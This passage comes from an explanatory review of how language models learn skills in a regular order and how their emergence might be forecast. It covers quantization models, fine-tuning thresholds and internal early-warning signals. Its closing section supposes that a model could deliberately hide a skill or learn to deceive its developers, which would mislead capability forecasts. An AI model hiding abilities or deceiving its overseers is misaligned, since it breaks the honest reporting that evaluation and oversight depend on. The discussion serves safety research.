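Joining the parts did not make the model noticeably better at predicting the sequences. Quirke and colleagues speculate that joining them stops the German detectors from reacting to text in other languages. A circuit can therefore form from existing parts without a new skill appearing, and a test of the model's answers would not detect the change.

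### Is "component before composite" the same as "coarse before fine"?

The two orders overlap when "coarse" means a simple function. Forming a gerund and capitalising it takes more steps than forming the gerund alone, so the composite function is more complex on most measures. But Liu and colleagues note that existing measures of function complexity can't be used to rank tasks like theirs.

When "coarse" means a broad category, a coarse-to-fine order can conflict with an order that puts components first. "Running" is a component of "RUNNING" but not a broader category. In the example of the lamp and three switches, a network could first compute whether the first two switches differ and then combine the answer with the third switch. The broadest distinction, between "on" and "off", would then come last, after its components. A tree of kinds differs from a tree of parts in the same way.

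In the German circuit, the neuron that detects German text formed at about the same time as the detectors for particular three-token sequences. If the model learned broad distinctions before narrow ones, the German neuron should have formed first. But this comparison is rough. Many of the model's abilities improved together at that stage, perhaps because the learning rate was still rising from its low starting value.

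The mechanisms also differ. In the linear network, each mode grows independently, so already being able to tell animals from plants doesn't help the network learn to tell the canary from the salmon sooner. The broad distinction comes first only because it is stronger. A previous-token head comes before an induction head because the induction head cannot work without it, and supplying the previous-token head makes the induction head form sooner. One could test an image classifier the same way by building in the distinction between animals and artefacts and checking whether it learns dog breeds sooner. Curricula that begin with broad labels come close to this test, and their results so far are mixed.

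## What a regular order would let one forecast

A list of skills in the order that models learn them is not yet a forecast. It may show that translation comes after capital letters, but not how many more tokens translation will take, or where to put a skill that no model has shown. An argument from learning order to forecasts needs four premises:

1. The order is stable, so repeating the same training would produce it again.
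2. It carries over to larger models, new data and later stages of training.
3. Researchers can place a skill in the order before any model has it.
4. They can convert that place into a number of steps, a token count or a value of the loss.

### Chance differences between runs

The main evidence for a stable order is the agreement between models. Their rank correlation is 0.81 under fixed thresholds but much lower under relative ones. The best evidence against it comes from *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which compared ten Pythia runs at each of five sizes. In one task, the model saw a sequence of numbers and then had to complete a repetition of it. Runs of the same size learned this at very different points in training, and some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average,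 and every run with 160 or 410 million weights succeeded.

However, skills that emerge at random times can still emerge in a predictable order. Suppose the emergence times of two skills vary independently between runs, each with a standard deviation of 1,000 steps. If the skills are 500 steps apart on average, they swap places in about 36 percent of runs. If they are 5,000 steps apart, they swap in about one run in 5,000. A run that learns one skill late may also learn the others late, which would preserve the order even between skills with similar average times.

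Some skills may have no fixed learning order. Baherwani and colleagues also trained a small transformer to compute 16 outputs, each of which depended on three input bits the way the lamp depends on its three switches. The outputs were equally hard, and the transformer learned them in a different order from run to run.

The runs that never learned the repetition task are a bigger problem for forecasting. Larger models failed less often, but developers most want to forecast skills at the limit of what their models can do. Even a very large model may never learn those skills, just as some small Pythia models never learned repetition.

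### Larger models, new data and later training

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) provide the best support for the second premise in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion weights, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. When they plotted scores on 12 tasks against training loss, models of different sizes fell on the same curves. Size therefore seems to affect how soon a model reaches a given loss, but not what it can do at that loss.

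Eight of the tasks improved from the start. The other four stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. These were MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and school mathematics problems from GSM8K in English and Chinese. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) describes a similar result for an artificial memory task, where all but one of the models began to succeed at nearly the same loss. A shared threshold helps to transfer a forecast between model sizes, but it does not predict which of the four tasks will improve first.

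A forecast is harder to transfer to new data. Losses on different texts, or with different tokenisers, are not directly comparable. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models with equal loss have equal capabilities, even across architectures and tokenisers, provided the training data stay the same. When the data change, the threshold can move. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) compared two series of OpenLLaMA models that differed only in their training text. The second series rose above chance on MMLU earlier, even with loss measured on a common text.

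The comparison also depends on which common text researchers use to measure loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) compared models trained on two text collections, C4 and RedPajama, on questions about conversations. The RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner when the researchers measured loss on C4, but the C4 models seemed to improve sooner when they measured it on computer code.

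After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model on selected examples and often use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good outputs. Liu and colleagues established their order of skills for pretraining only. Fine-tuning on one task can make that skill appear much earlier and so change its place in the order. The pretraining order may still show which components a model has when reinforcement learning begins, but it may not predict what the model learns next.

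### Placing a skill by how often it is useful

How could anyone rank a skill that no model has? The clearest proposal is the *quantization model*, which Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, developed to explain why loss falls smoothly while particular skills appear suddenly. It treats knowledge and skills as separate units, or *quanta*, each of which a network has either learned or not. If we rank them by how often they help to predict the training data, the skill at rank $k$ is useful with probability

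$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

and the network learns them in that order. Frequency has much the same role here as the strength of a mode in a linear network. To place a new skill, researchers would estimate how often it would help to predict the training text.

Michaud and colleagues tested the model on 500 versions of the lamp problem. In each version, the network had to tell whether an odd number of three particular switches, out of 100, were up, and a label indicated which version applied. Some versions were much more common than others, with $\alpha = 0.4$. The networks learned them roughly in order of frequency. The loss on each version stayed level and then dropped, while the average loss fell smoothly. But all 500 versions were equally hard, so the test doesn't show whether networks would learn a rare, easy skill before a common, difficult one.

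Ordinary text doesn't come divided into skills, so the researchers looked for them by grouping 10,000 tokens according to which weights in the smallest Pythia model affected their loss. In one group, the tokens continued a numerical sequence. Because the researchers used only tokens that the model already predicted confidently and correctly, the method doesn't find the skills a model lacks, which are the ones a forecast is about.

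"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" also treats skills as independent, although it suggests that a hierarchy of dependencies might be more realistic. A model may not learn a common skill until it has learned a rarer component of that skill. Most of Liu and colleagues' composite tasks emerged with or after the last of their components, so a reasonable first estimate is that a model learns a skill at the point its frequency predicts or just after its last component, whichever is later.

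### From a place to a token count

The quantization model makes the step from order to time explicit. Suppose a network needs $\tau$ examples of a skill to learn it. A training set of $D$ examples contains about $Dp_k$ that use skill $k$, so the rank $n$ of the last skill learned follows

$$n \propto \left(\frac{D}{\tau}\right)^{1/(\alpha+1)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, a network trained on ten times the data learns $10^{1/1.5} \approx 4.6$ times as many skills. A network that had learned 100 skills would reach about 464. The gap between the loss and its lowest possible value is proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$, where $n$ is the number of skills learned, so the gap falls to about 46 percent of its previous size.

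If a skill's frequency is known, its rank isn't needed to forecast when it will be learned. With $\tau = 1{,}000$ and each token counted as an example, a skill that helps with one token in a million takes a billion tokens to learn, and one that helps with one token in a billion takes a trillion.

If only the rank is known, the forecast depends heavily on $\alpha$. For Pythia, the estimate of $\alpha$ is 0.083 from the relation between loss and model size, and 0.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, from the sizes of the token groups. A skill whose rank number is 100 times another's would take about 150 times as much data with the first value and 300 times as much with the second.

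*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the quantization model to training that goes through the same text several times, and assumes that repetition adds no new rare skills. When estimating the number of skills learned, four passes through 100 billion tokens would then count as 100 billion tokens, not 400 billion. In this version, that number depends on both the amount of distinct text and the number of weights.

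*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) raises a more serious objection, reporting that the quantization model usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. The paper's alternative, the Domino model, predicts that loss falls with steps at the same rate as with parameters. In the worked case, ten times the steps would then yield ten times as many skills, instead of 4.6 times as many. If the Domino model is closer to the truth, the quantization model will tend to predict skills too late, which is worse for a warning than predicting them too early. The choice of optimiser can also change when skills appear.

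### Jumps that depend on the score

In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many apparent jumps in ability come from how researchers score answers. For example, if a ten-token answer counts only when every token is right, and errors are independent, steady progress on single tokens looks like a sudden gain.

| Accuracy on each token | Completely correct answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
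| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

Anyone who tracked accuracy on single tokens could see the improvement coming, but such gradual improvement doesn't explain every jump. When Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval using the probability of the correct option, which can rise gradually, the score still stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score, another continuous measure, improved earlier but remained no better than the 0.75 a model gets by assigning 25 percent probability to each of four options.

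Baherwani and colleagues (2026) found a similar case within single training runs. The probability of the correct token stayed very low, then jumped between two checkpoints. Copying attention patterns from the later checkpoint into the earlier one recovered most of the skill, so the jump reflects a change inside the model. But the checkpoints were mostly 1,000 steps apart, and a plot of probabilities can hide progress because a hundredfold rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 looks flat.

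An average can also hide jumps. In the quantization model with $\alpha = 0.5$, the skill at rank 100 helps with about 0.04 percent of tokens. If learning it lowers the loss on those tokens by 5, the average loss falls by only 0.002. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) suggested that a smooth curve can conceal many such transitions, and *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) developed a method to find them. The method splits changes in the loss along directions in which the weights move during training, and groups examples whose losses change together. In arithmetic and English text, some of these groups corresponded to recognisable skills.

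Baherwani and colleagues found the same thing in their transformer with 16 outputs, where each drop in the loss came from learning a single output. Splitting up the loss can therefore show more precisely when a model learned a skill, even one nobody thought to test, but only after the fact.

Forecasts of test scores from loss have a mixed record. Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks and found that scores on only 18 (39 percent) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. Scores on the others got worse, rose and fell, jumped, fluctuated or showed no trend. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, followed a clean trend in one set of experiments but not in another that used fewer answer choices and differed in other details. The researchers note that better methods may make such forecasts more reliable.

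Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) improved one part of the process, forecasting a larger model's loss from small models. They fitted trends to models with 4 to 34 million weights and tested those trends on models with up to 268 million. With only four combinations of training settings at each size, they found no usable trend, but with 256 they could forecast the loss accurately. Small models are especially sensitive to these settings, so a poorly tuned one can make a predictable trend look random. Even with a good forecast of the loss, predicting skill from it remains unreliable.

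### Fine-tuning as an early test

When every existing model performs at chance on a skill, there is no trend to extrapolate. Snell and colleagues create one by fine-tuning. A model trained briefly on examples of a task starts to beat chance at a higher loss than it would with ordinary prompting, and more examples raise that loss further. The researchers fine-tune weak checkpoints on different numbers of examples, measure how this threshold changes, and estimate where it would be with almost no examples.

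They describe a model's score as flat until the loss $L$ falls below a threshold $E$, then rising in a straight line. The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples $m$:

$$E(m) = k(\log m)^{\beta} + C$$

The constants $k$, $\beta$ and $C$ come from the fine-tuned models. Setting $m$ to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt gives the forecast.

The researchers fitted this curve to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion weights, then compared its forecasts with results from models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tasks, the forecast was within 0.1 *nats* of the true threshold. A nat is the unit of loss calculated with natural logarithms. Forecasting took up to 4.3 times less training compute for MMLU and 3.9 times less for GSM8K, but only about 2 times less for CommonsenseQA and for CoLA, which tests judgements of grammar.

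The researchers also forecast when models like LLaMA 2 would begin to solve the difficult programming problems in APPS, which the largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion weights, almost never solved. They put the threshold 0.15 nats below that model's loss and estimated that reaching it would take about 325 billion weights, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. At that scale, an error of 0.1 nats could change the forecast size by a factor of nearly three. They had no larger LLaMA 2 model to check the forecast against.

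The researchers also say they don't know whether fine-tuning reveals an ability the model already partly has or speeds up the learning of a new one.

### Warnings from inside the model

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) used an internal feature, the previous-token head, to forecast when individual runs would develop the ability to copy from earlier in a text, which depends on induction heads. In 30 runs of a two-layer transformer with identical settings, this skill appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The previous-token head passed a set threshold a median of 975 steps earlier, and the skill appeared sooner in runs where the head passed it sooner (rank correlation 0.977). A threshold on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning.

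Howe then fixed the rule and tested it on new runs. The rule's 300-step forecast window contained the true time in 10 of 10 runs of a wider model and 9 of 10 runs with a new artificial language. But halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap between the head and the skill. Forecasting with a proportion worked better than using a fixed delay. Across 80 runs, the warning typically came 84 percent of the way to the skill, so after a warning at step 5,000, one would expect the skill at about step 5,950.

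The early sign can also give false alarms. Howe designed a language in which looking at the previous token was useful for another reason, and trained ten models on it under conditions that prevented them from learning to copy. All ten developed the previous-token head, so the rule wrongly predicted copying in every case. A stricter rule, which also required early signs of copying in the model's output, made none of these errors.

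These models are small and trained on artificial languages, and researchers already understood the skill's mechanism. Larger models provide some support. After a billion tokens, OLMo-2 had a previous-token head above Howe's threshold but could not yet copy. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) similarly describes models that gradually build internal features before they suddenly master a task.

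### What a developer could do

Forecasting what a model will encode or compute is different from forecasting what it will be able to do, because an internal feature can develop without a corresponding capability. In the German circuit, a connection between existing parts developed without a noticeable new skill. In Howe's artificial language, the previous-token head formed without the model gaining the ability to copy.

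Forecasting when features form would mainly help developers choose which checkpoints to save and inspect. If Pythia's developers had expected many features to begin forming around step 1,000, they could have saved more checkpoints just before then. Saving a checkpoint takes few resources compared with repeating a training run, so even a rough forecast would be useful.

Liu and colleagues suggest checking whether a model acquires capabilities ahead of or behind schedule. Since a task's place in the order varies a good deal between models, a small deviation means little. But if a model could do three-step arithmetic before it could form plurals, developers would have reason to investigate. They might find that the test questions had leaked into the training data, or that the data contained an unusual amount of arithmetic.

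Developers could also use the appearance of simpler skills to decide when to test for a composite skill. It would be safer to start when the first component works and test more often as the others appear, because some composites emerge before one of their components. For example, once a model can either translate from Spanish or capitalise words, developers could start testing whether it can do both together.

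### Dangerous and deceptive behaviour

Snell and colleagues give deception and biological risks as reasons to want forecasts, but tested neither. Some dangerous capabilities closely resemble the skills they tested. Writing malicious software, for instance, is a form of programming, and developers could fine-tune a weak model on related tasks in a controlled setting. The APPS forecast is the closest example, though it remains unverified.

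Deception is harder to forecast because a test score may not show what a model can do. The methods described above treat a wrong answer as a sign that the model lacks the skill. If a model deliberately hid a skill, the skill would seem to have emerged later than it did.

A learning order for skills also covers only part of the problem. To deceive someone, a model needs some representation of what that person believes. This also helps it predict dialogue in a novel, so it would probably develop the ability even if it never deceived anyone. An alarm based on that ability alone could fail as Howe's alarm did in the language where the previous-token head had another use. A model's tendency to use the ability for deception may depend on later training, and the order found in pretraining may not apply there.

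The quantization model doesn't resolve this either. Training text contains many lies, but it is unclear which count as examples of the relevant skill. Training on a description of a card player's bluff may help a model deceive its developers, or it may have almost no effect.

Finally, researchers need cases to test an alarm on before they can trust it. Howe used dozens of runs in which the skill appeared and 33 in which it could not. For deception, researchers would have to produce the behaviour repeatedly in small models, then show that the same early signs apply to large ones. They would probably also want more warning than fine-tuning has given so far. Snell and colleagues contrast the fourfold lead in compute they got from fine-tuning with the thousandfold lead OpenAI has reported for a skill on which models already scored above chance.
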